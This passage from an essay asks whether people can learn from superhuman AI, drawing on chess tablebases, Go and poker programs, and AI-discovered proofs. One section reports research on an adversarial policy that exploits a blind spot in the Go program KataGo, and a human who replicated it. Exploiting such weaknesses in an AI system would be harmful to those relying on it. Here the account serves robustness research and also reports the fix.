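The replies differed on the structure of the win. One master saw no phases, only recurring features such as the queen suddenly moving far away to control important squares. Another divided the win into three parts: White frees the king in 10 moves, squeezes Black from both sides for 33, and drives the black pieces towards a corner for the last 28, "like a dog sending sheep into a pen".

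The third master wrote the longest analysis and recognised every manoeuvre in it. White pinned pieces, changed the direction of attack and used zugzwang, all of which players already knew. But the master could find no pattern in the order of the manoeuvres and suspected there was none. The master wrote that people invent phases when they translate a computer's play for other people, and asked, "but are they really there?"

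If the master was right, the steps of this strategy are all familiar, but there is no reason for their order that people could learn. One winning line is far too little to establish that, since it shows White's choice in only 71 of roughly 30 million positions, and the same master asked for more examples. The players also learned a simple rule from the computer, that the queen wins unless Black reaches a defensive position that analysts had studied in the 1760s. A player who might once have accepted a draw now has a reason to play on.

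Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that machines could find the missing concepts themselves and teach them to experts. By the end of 1988 they had reached a much easier problem, recognising illegal positions with two kings and a rook. A user gave their program, CIGOL, two positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too general, and the user rejected it. It then grouped the row numbers 4 and 5 with 5 and 6 as examples of a new relation and prompted the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent", a concept that CIGOL had found without help but that every chess beginner already knows.

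### Nunn's books and longer wins

John Nunn, a grandmaster and one of the 13 masters on the list, later wrote three books based on Thompson's tables (1992, 1994 and 1995), covering more than 20 types of ending. *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) treats them as a prime example of what people can extract from tablebases. Authors can use the tables to correct old verdicts, find new patterns and simplify the theory of an ending until players can use it at the board. Nunn expected endgame explanations to become still more "human friendly".

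Nunn taught his readers selected lessons, which are easier to learn than a strategy for every position. There may be fewer such lessons in longer wins. Thompson's six-piece tables include a win with a rook and knight against two knights that takes 262 moves with perfect play by both sides. Tim Krabbé, a chess writer and former championship player, thought a grandmaster would understand those moves no better than a beginner would.

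A very long win could still have an explanation. A short, reliable method might take 262 moves to carry out, just as a simple rule for nim can guide a player through a very long game. But even if such a method exists, a perfect record of moves does not include it. To use the strategy without the table, people would need a method that is short enough to remember and requires little calculation.

### Michie's human window

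Van Emden and Vellino use four ways of playing queen against rook to illustrate Michie's human window, the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out.

| Way of playing | Memory | Calculation | Use to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each position in a table | Very large | Almost none | Can carry it out but sees no reasons |
| Apply the rules of chess and search to the end | Very small | Enormous | Can understand it but can't carry it out |
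| Match types of position to moves | Moderate | Moderate | Can do both if the rules are few and meaningful |
| Match types of position to short-term goals, then search for a way to reach the goal | Moderate | Moderate | Can do both if the goals are few and close enough |

Intermediate goals help because the number of possible lines grows exponentially with the length of the search. Suppose a player considers ten moves at every turn and the win is 12 half-moves away. Searching to the end means looking at 10¹² (a trillion) lines. If the player knows three goals, each four half-moves apart, the total falls to 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000, and with six goals, each two half-moves apart, it falls to 6 × 10² = 600. Every additional goal reduces the calculation but gives the player one more thing to remember, so a strategy with too many goals becomes unusable again.

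Van Emden and Vellino argue that concepts such as these goals save money as well as making a program understandable. Adding a little stored information to pure search saves a great deal of calculation, and adding a little calculation to a complete table lets the program store much less. Further savings in either calculation or storage require progressively more of the other, so the cheapest computer that could do the job would run a program between these two extremes.

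Their argument is based on the general shape of these trade-offs, not on measurements of actual programs. It also concerns the memory and processing that a computer needs. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, so a program that a computer runs easily may still be far outside the human window. Michie thought that whether a window existed at all had to be investigated separately for each task.

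He thought the answer mattered outside chess, wherever people have to supervise machines. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a rolling mill but kept human operators to take over if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to hold back, they failed to step in when needed.

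Writing rules inside the window has proved difficult even for king and pawn against king, which has only about 81,650 legal positions with White to move. Haworth notes that in about three quarters of the Black-to-move positions that White wins, White just has to run the pawn to the far end of the board. The other wins are harder. With the white king on d1, a pawn on c3 and the black king on f8, White wins by moving the king diagonally to c2 but only draws by moving it straight ahead to d2. The move to c2 works because it lets White's king gain the opposition, a face-off in which the other king has to give way. But programmers who kept adding rules for this ending kept finding positions where their rules gave the wrong result.

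Niblett produced a strategy for the pawn ending and proved it correct. But in rook against knight, the computer scientist Ivan Bratko wrote rules for the weaker side that contained errors, and Niblett showed that the second version was incorrect too. Niblett also found that trying to build a correct strategy this way led to a system that was hard to modify and understand. Rules in familiar chess language can therefore fall outside the human window as their writers deal with more exceptions.

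### Rules for checkmate with bishop and knight

Bratko later worked with Matej Guid, Martin Možina and Aleksander Sadikov on the ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king. White can force checkmate from all but a few positions, but this may take 33 moves with perfect play, and even grandmasters have failed to do it. White can force checkmate only in a corner of the colour the bishop moves on, so the lone king heads for one of the other corners.

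The researchers developed a method in which a teacher and a learning program together work out if-then rules for playing an ending. These were meant to sit between the rules of chess and the perfect moves. The rules of chess determine every winning move, but deriving one takes too much calculation, and memorising them all is impossible. *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames*, by Guid, Možina and colleagues, describes a computer tutor that uses the resulting set of no more than 11 rules.

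Each rule states when to pursue a particular goal. A simple rule might be: "If the lone king is at the edge and you can cut off its path to the wrong corner, do so." The player then has to find the moves. There are usually several ways to reach a goal, and the player may choose any of them.

The goal must be achievable within a fixed number of half-moves, which the researchers set before they derive the rules. This number affects how complicated the rules become, so they can adjust it to the learner's ability. A strong player can look further ahead and needs less detailed guidance. In terms of the human window, the learner must remember the 11 rules and calculate up to the limit on half-moves.

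The rules don't reproduce the tablebase's play, because a goal can take longer to reach than the quickest checkmate would, and a learner may take a roundabout route to it. But Guid and colleagues report that the rules lead to checkmate within 50 moves even when the player takes the slowest permitted route to every goal. From the hardest position, a learner can take 17 more moves than a perfect player and still win. The strategy is therefore correct but not optimal by Niblett's definition.

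The tutor gives the learner a position and a goal, and a search program checks each of the learner's moves. The tutor responds differently to a move that misses the goal but still brings checkmate closer than to a plain mistake. Learners can also play against the computer without the tutor intervening, though they can still ask for basic hints. Without those hints, this mode would test whether learners can replicate the strategy.

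Experienced chess trainers judged the instructions very positively, and a pilot experiment with students gave encouraging results. Trainers can tell whether rules are clear and sensible, but their approval doesn't show how much students learn from them. When Guid and colleagues described the tutor in 2013, they still listed measuring its educational effect as future work. To measure the effect of its explanations, they would need to compare its students with a self-study group.

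## What players learned from Go and poker programs

Go has no tablebase, so in most positions nobody knows for certain which move is best. But professionals have been able to study programs stronger than themselves since about 2016, and databases record their games from before and after that date. Researchers can therefore measure how much the whole profession has learned from superhuman play.

### Move 37

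AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge of the board. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account by David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team. He explains that Go players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, and some players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake.

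Players followed this convention because a shoulder hit gives the opponent territory along the edge in return for influence over the centre. The further from the edge it is played, the more territory the opponent gets, and on the fifth line that seemed too much to give up for the influence gained.

Marc Lanctot, another DeepMind researcher, watched from London, where a colleague who knew Go well was explaining the moves. The move surprised the colleague, who said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo might be planning. According to Silver, the stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game, and players now regard this kind of move as reasonable.

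Players can therefore say what Move 37 achieved, but a move is easier to explain once the game is over. To show that they understand it, they would have to identify the positions where a shoulder hit on the fifth line is a mistake, which Silver's account doesn't cover. Professionals still find some of the programs' moves baffling. towforce (2026), in *Article*, quotes a magazine article in which a top player named Kim says of AI, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension."

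### Better moves after 2016

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the change across 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move with KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, which simulated 10,000 continuations per move, or 58 billion in total, and chose a move of its own. The quality score is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the estimated chances of winning with KataGo's move and with the professional's. If KataGo gives its own move a 52 percent chance and the professional's move 49 percent, the professional scores 97.

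The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. They measured novelty by subtracting that move's number from 60, so a game that leaves known sequences at move 10 scores 50. Novelty jumped after 2016, even though it should fall over time as the database grows and new sequences become harder to find.

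Before then, these novel moves were on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which reduced the difference to 0.09 points.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied a shorter period in more detail. It compared 750,990 moves from 25,033 games before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first program of this kind that anyone could use. Before the release, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30 percent. Players made fewer errors of ten points or more, and their worst mistake in each game was 4 to 7 points smaller.

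That still leaves a gap of about 1.7 percentage points per move. Against an opponent that made no mistakes, ten average moves would lower the professional's chance of winning an even game from 50 to 33 percent.

Neither study could compare these players with similar professionals who had no access to the programs. But the quality of play had barely changed for decades, so something else is unlikely to have caused the jump at exactly that time. Using a program to score moves is also a problem, because a player who copied one of KataGo's mistakes would get the top score for it. Such mistakes are too rare in ordinary games to explain much of the improvement.

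### Memorised openings and understanding

Choi and colleagues found that moves improved most early in the game and that young players improved more than older ones. Players would show the same pattern if they had only memorised the programs' openings, since positions repeat mainly at the start of a game. The researchers suggest that young players are more open to new technology and better at using it.

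Professionals have copied the programs' openings. *Joseki* are standard corner sequences that are supposed to leave both players even. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The sequence that became the most popular after Leela's release had almost never appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7 percent. The combined share of the four most common sequences had stayed between 8 and 13 percent for years, then rose to as much as 37 percent. Players also spent less time on these moves and more on the later part of the game, which they couldn't prepare.

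Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising could account for all of the improvement:

- About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- Players also responded better when their opponent had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
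- Novelty still rose after the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if people had already seen them.

These results make it unlikely that players only recited whole sequences, but they are weaker evidence against memorising smaller pieces. A position can be new as a whole even though each corner is familiar, so a memorised corner sequence may still help at move 30. A player might also remember the program's second choice, which would count as a different move but still be good.

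The same distinction explains how novelty could rise while variety fell. Shin and colleagues looked at the order of moves across the whole board, but the 2025 study looked at each corner separately. Players can combine a few popular corner sequences in new ways.

The best players changed their openings the most. In 2021, the ten most popular corner sequences made up 66.8 percent of the corner sequences that the top tenth of professionals started and 52.6 percent of those that the bottom tenth started. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs don't explain their moves, a player needs great skill to work out why a sequence is good and how to continue from it. That is plausible, but the figures don't show why the best players adopted the sequences more often. The best players may also have spent more time studying with the programs.

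How players study also seems to matter. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that seeing a program's reasoning helps people make better decisions, while seeing only its moves may not help much. A Go program's reasoning consists of the lines it searched and its estimate of each position, so players still have to work out what makes a position good.

In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse describes how he tests his theories on KataGo. For example, he might theorize that playing two moves in a different order would gain half a point. If KataGo's estimate falls by three points instead, he looks for the reason and revises the theory. This comes close to the test for understanding, because he has to predict what will happen when the position changes. It also gives students feedback on their theories, which John Roycroft had very little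 of when he prepared to play the bishops' side against a perfect chess table.

Morse thinks professionals now rely less on long memorised sequences than on the principles behind them. Players first expected to copy new patterns from the programs, but it was more useful to learn that they could abandon any pattern partway through if another part of the board mattered more. They can apply this in positions nobody has seen before.

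### How close the best players have come

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the opening in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* to measure how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. For each position, they linked groups of stones and contested areas according to how much an extra stone changed KataGo's forecast of who would control both. Their measure, which they call tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. It grows when many parts of the board are strongly linked.

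Professionals' games have had more tension since 2016 than before, almost as much as those of Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Ordinary improvement can't explain this, because tension falls as amateurs get better. But the increase began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so learning from superhuman play can't explain all of it.

In evenly balanced positions, professionals make more errors as the middle game goes on, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play more complex positions but still handle them less well than programs do.

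Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, tested the remaining gap in July 2026 by playing three games against KataGo, each with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. Morse says that another program, FineArt, wins around 90 percent of its casual games against professionals who have the same advantage. The time rules also favoured Shin Jinseo. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game plus 30 seconds for each move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

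He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. In the second, he chose a notoriously complicated corner sequence to fill space and protect his lead. Morse says he played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. In the third, he gave up only about 7 points of his starting advantage, partly on purpose to keep the position simple. The result was impressive, but he needed a head start.

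Morse thinks Shin Jinseo was at least as good as KataGo at calculating moves ahead, but worse at judging the positions they led to. Shin Jinseo might see two completely different continuations, each of which should win by seven to nine points, and be unable to tell which was better. KataGo makes that judgement with its network, and its weights don't show the reasons for it. If Morse is right, people are furthest behind in the part of the strategy that is hardest to learn from a game record, though his view is one teacher's impression of three games.

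The share of a player's moves that match the program's is a poor measure of the gap between them, because several moves may be equally good. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* puts Shin Jinseo's share at over 37 percent. A study by Shin and colleagues found a higher share, 40 percent, for professionals in general, including those who played decades before AlphaGo, but that figure covers only the first 60 moves.

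### A plan that beats KataGo

The clearest case of a person replicating a machine's strategy comes from a program that is bad at Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes this program, an adversary trained only to beat KataGo. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, the adversary learned by playing fixed versions of KataGo, and it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and faced stronger versions as it improved.

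The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained another adversary, which won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

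Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and worked out its plan:

1. Build a small group of stones and lure the opponent into surrounding it, so that the opponent's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture of the ring certain before the opponent notices the danger.
4. Meanwhile, secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

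KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically over 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't drop to a losing level until one move before the capture.

Pelrine then used the plan without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a popular Go server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage so large that a top professional who had it would almost never lose. Other people have since used the plan against several strong programs.

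Pelrine seems to have understood the plan, not just copied moves. The adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, a program it hadn't trained on. Pelrine won 6 of 9 against the same program, according to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero searched less deeply in his games, but he also beat it at a much stronger setting. Leela Zero responded differently, so he had to adjust the plan, and he did this better than the adversary that discovered it.

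The plan was easy to learn because it consists of a few goals that apply in every game, and Pelrine could use his own skill to reach them. He also didn't need to play precisely. KataGo didn't detect a trap that a person would easily see and avoid, so Pelrine had plenty of time to complete it. In Michie's terms, the plan fits inside the human window.

But the adversary plays Go at a beginner's level overall, ranking around 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games against the public. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Its strategy is superhuman only against opponents with one blind spot. Pelrine's success shows that people can learn such a strategy from game records alone, but it gives little evidence about whether they could learn the strategy that makes KataGo strong against everyone else.

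Morse believes that this weakness became famous because people could easily understand it, and that KataGo has many others. Some may involve patterns that are much harder to recognise.

The plan also stopped working. The adversary's success rate collapsed after KataGo's developers began 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the plan was under way. After more training, the adversary won 47 percent of its games against the improved KataGo with a variation on the same idea. Morse says that people who try the plan against KataGo now will fail. People who learn a strategy that depends on an opponent's weakness need a new strategy when the opponent changes.

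### Bluffing at the right rate

Poker players face an extra difficulty because a good strategy has to be partly random. If a player bets big only with strong cards, opponents can fold whenever they see a big bet. A good player therefore also bluffs, but unpredictably and at the right rate. A strategy that chooses between actions with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

In a simple case, one can calculate the right rate by hand. Suppose there is an amount *P* in the pot and a player makes a final bet of *B*, holding either unbeatable cards or nothing. An opponent who matches the bet wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* otherwise. If a share *q* of these bets are bluffs, matching them earns on average

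*q*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *q*)*B*

which is zero when *q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). With $100 in the pot and a $100 bet, a third of the bets should be bluffs. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can safely give up every time. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent gains by always matching the bet.

Anyone can learn this formula, but it doesn't cover which cards to bluff with or what to do earlier in the hand. In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and the players share up to five more. One player's cards and the shared ones can form about 2.8 billion combinations, before counting the different ways to bet. Many are equivalent because the suits are interchangeable, but there are still far too many for anyone to memorise an action for each.

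Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at two-player Texas Hold'em in 2017, often made bets much larger than the pot. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, its co-creator Noam Brown says that with $100 in the pot, people usually bet between $25 and $100, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. By the formula, almost half of such bets should be bluffs. Professionals with the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes trying to decide whether Libratus was bluffing.

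Good players had avoided these bets because they associated them with bad players, who often bet everything for no reason. After the match, the professionals said they would use them more, and Brown says the bets have become much more popular in high-stakes games. He adds that they work only in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. Players have adopted the idea, but we can't tell from the bets' popularity how closely players match that balance.

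At the end of each day, the professionals playing Libratus received a list of every hand it had held, including cards that would normally have stayed hidden, but they still lost. Professionals now train regularly with poker programs, which gives them much longer to learn.

People may also understand a strategy and decide not to use it. Dharna and colleagues describe Markus Zijlstra, an expert at Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. He learned from a program called Diplodocus to retreat to areas that are easy to defend instead of protecting his home territory, and he kept up with the program for a long time in one tournament. But he won't play its full opening for Germany, which is disastrous if France attacks. He suspects the opening would improve his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could otherwise have done well in.

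## Proofs and algorithms found by AI

A mathematical proof consists of reasons, which Go and poker programs don't provide for their moves. Each step follows from earlier ones, so a patient reader can follow and check the proof, as can a computer. A new algorithm, a step-by-step method for solving every case of a problem, usually comes with a proof that it works. People should therefore find it easier to learn from a superhuman mathematician than from a superhuman Go player. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, and mathematicians began working through the results.

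Checking every step of a proof doesn't guarantee understanding, however. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls starting graduate school in 1985 and spending many hours on a handwritten proof of the switching lemma, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

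A proof also leaves out how its author found it. When an AI system discovers an algorithm, people might want to understand both the algorithm and the system's strategy for finding algorithms. The proof explains only the algorithm, so someone could understand the proof completely and be no better at finding other algorithms.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, but nobody could check their proof without a computer. They drew up a list of more than 1,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries, chosen so that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a map containing it could not be the smallest, because some smaller map would need five colours too. This meant that no map needs five colours.

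In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko called the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem unsurveyable because nobody could check it by hand. He asked whether it was a proof, since mathematicians were trusting a computer much as scientists trust an experiment.

Other mathematicians later cut the list to 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole argument with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. His verification removed most of the doubt about errors, but a reader who understood the plan of the proof still couldn't explain why all 633 cases worked out.

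### A five-page counterexample

Some AI proofs are short enough for one person to check. An internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude found a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which the company released on 2 December 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long.

The problem is about rules that turn one list of numbers, possibly infinite, into another. One rule shifts every number one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front, so that 5, 2, 7, … becomes 0, 5, 2, 7, …. Shifting a list that begins with 0 gives another list that begins with 0, so these lists form a smaller space that the rule never moves a list out of. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved rule has a smaller space like this, and Claude's counterexample is a well-behaved rule that has none.

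Anthropic's researchers read Claude's proof, confirmed it and improved its presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

The auditors also traced every definition to make sure the theorem was about Hilbert spaces rather than the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians already had counterexamples. A proof checker can't catch that kind of mix-up because it checks only that the stated theorem follows, so people have to confirm that it is the theorem they wanted.

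Five pages can still be hard to read. By early December, specialists outside Anthropic had been able to study the paper for only a few days, which is too little time to tell whether they can adapt the construction to other problems.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists often rely on unproved assumptions that certain problems can't be solved quickly. In October 2026, one of these assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false.

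ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a row of on-off switches has a setting that satisfies every rule on a list. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and a setting satisfies the rule if at least one of them is in its given position. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings. ETH held that even the best method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for the hardest lists, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

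On 26 October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in a 67-page paper (Hermes, 2026, *ETH Is Dead*). Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, called the first version completely unreadable (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). He, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, therefore produced a clearer version before OpenAI released anything.

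By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's, and notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that both proofs were designed to be simple, not to give the best possible running time. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. Their proof is strong evidence that people can understand the result, but weaker evidence of what people could do without a machine's help.

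许 reports that the team behind the readable version wants to set up a working group to write a proof that humans can fully read, and plans to hold an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and one in person in 2027. Anthropic posted its own refutation a day after OpenAI's, as *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts" on the site that hosts it.

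Researchers also extended the result within weeks, but that didn't always require understanding it. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) is about changing as few links as possible to split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. It proves that any fast algorithm for 3-SAT yields a fast one for this problem, so its readers need to know only that a fast 3-SAT algorithm exists. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that had relied on ETH can be rebuilt using an older, weaker hypothesis that remains plausible. It starts from the fact that ETH is false and doesn't depend on why.

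### Why the saving keeps growing

One idea in the refutation can be explained without the full proof. Suppose an algorithm takes about 2ʳⁿ steps. An ordinary improvement reduces *r* once. Under ETH, *r* could never fall below some fixed level, so a refutation needs a way to keep reducing *r*.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes how the algorithm does this. It works on networks in levels. Each level squares the number of nodes and reduces the exponent, measured per bit on the network's edges, by a constant factor. A factor of about 0.71 roughly fits the published running time. Starting from an invented network of 16 nodes, that gives:

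| Level | Nodes | Exponent compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 1 | 256 | 71% |
| 2 | 65,536 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.3 billion | 35% |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 25% |

The number of levels has no limit, so the exponent can get arbitrarily close to zero, and the hypothesis is false. But the networks grow so fast that bringing the exponent below a tenth of its starting value takes seven levels and more than 10¹⁵⁰ nodes, which makes the algorithm useless in practice. The same paper estimates that no algorithm of this type would beat existing methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

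Readers can test whether they understand this by working out what would happen if the algorithm were different. For example, if each level halved the exponent, two levels would achieve what now takes four, and 65,536 nodes would be enough to reach 25 percent. The explanation is only partial, because it leaves out where the saving at each level comes from. Readers need one of the proofs to learn that.

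### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that a known formula predicts the number of primes below any number *x* with an error not much larger than the square root of *x*.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking such an important proof usually takes months.

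The proof has been hard to put into a form people can understand. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At 50 lines to a page, the code would fill 340,000 pages, so the prose version was at most about a quarter shorter.

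Someone who read 20 pages every day would need 34 years to read the prose. That is just about possible in one career, and a team could divide up the work. But they might check every step and still have no idea why the proof works, as happened to Fortnow when he was a student. Romero wrote that mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true without knowing the "hows" or "whys".

The Riemann proof is also harder for people to follow as a whole than the proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken explained their plan and left only the individual cases to a computer. Yates suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37 moment", but Go players understood the purpose of AlphaGo's move by the end of the game. At the beginning of December, mathematicians had had the Riemann proof for two weeks and could still explain far less of it than the checkers had verified.

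### Solving as a proxy for understanding

Before AI, solving a famous problem was good evidence of understanding, because people usually had to develop new ideas to do it. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that this evidence was becoming unreliable. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

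The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems and could help people understand mathematics. They object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark and rushing to announce solutions without properly writing them up or isolating the new methods. In the past, a community would spend years discussing and simplifying a proof until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists argue that without mathematicians willing to do this work, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive".

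More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within days. The mathematician Sang-il Oum supported it, saying that some companies care only about having solved a problem and neglect the work of understanding and developing the solution (정, 2026, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*).

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that repeated differences of other powers also end in a constant. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he later studied them, which a finished proof from a machine would not have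 done.

But Gowers doesn't think understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do that, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a way to get there. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that understanding has always been selective. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't digested. Nguyen is right that people can build on a proof without understanding it, as the work on splitting networks into groups shows. But he also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury".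 That is a reason not to worry if the universal claim is false, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

In the second response, the mathematician Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters, but says universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers and can hardly blame machines for being good at it. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. If such rewards affect how many proofs people understand, then when nobody understands a proof, it may be because nobody had enough reason to study it.

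### Which proofs people simplify

The quick simplifications support the claim that people can understand what AI discovers, but they are not a representative sample. Brunner and colleagues estimate that hundreds if not thousands of results relied on ETH, so many experts had a reason to set aside other work, and few results get that much attention. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems at once, according to Fortnow's post *Open No More* (2026). A fairer test would be to pick 20 of those manuscripts at random, give specialists a month with each, and count how many they could shorten and then adapt to a slightly different problem.

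The length of the original proof seems to matter as well as attention, which can't be the whole explanation because the Riemann hypothesis got more of it than ETH. Experts could read all 67 pages of a proof before shortening it to 18, but nobody can read 17 million lines quickly.

The sample is also narrow because people chose all of these problems. They therefore already had the concepts needed to state them, and often a long record of failed attempts to compare a solution with. A superintelligence might find useful algorithms for problems that nobody has thought of, and people would then have to understand the problem before they could study the proof.

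Slow progress in understanding a proof wouldn't show that it is beyond humans. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs, even after hearing its authors explain it. Irit Dinur later found a much simpler proof. AI may also speed up this work, since a reader who gets stuck can ask a model for help with a single step. The Riemann hypothesis may have a 50-page proof that nobody has found. But logicians have shown that some theorems with short statements have only extremely long proofs, and nobody has ruled out that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.

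## Turning a learned policy into rules people can use

A trained network, unlike a proof, doesn't include reasons for its choices, so people have to turn its policy into rules they can study. One way is distillation, or training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. Researchers can now do this well for many small tasks, but they have tested much less often whether the rules improve people's performance.

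### Distillation with VIPER

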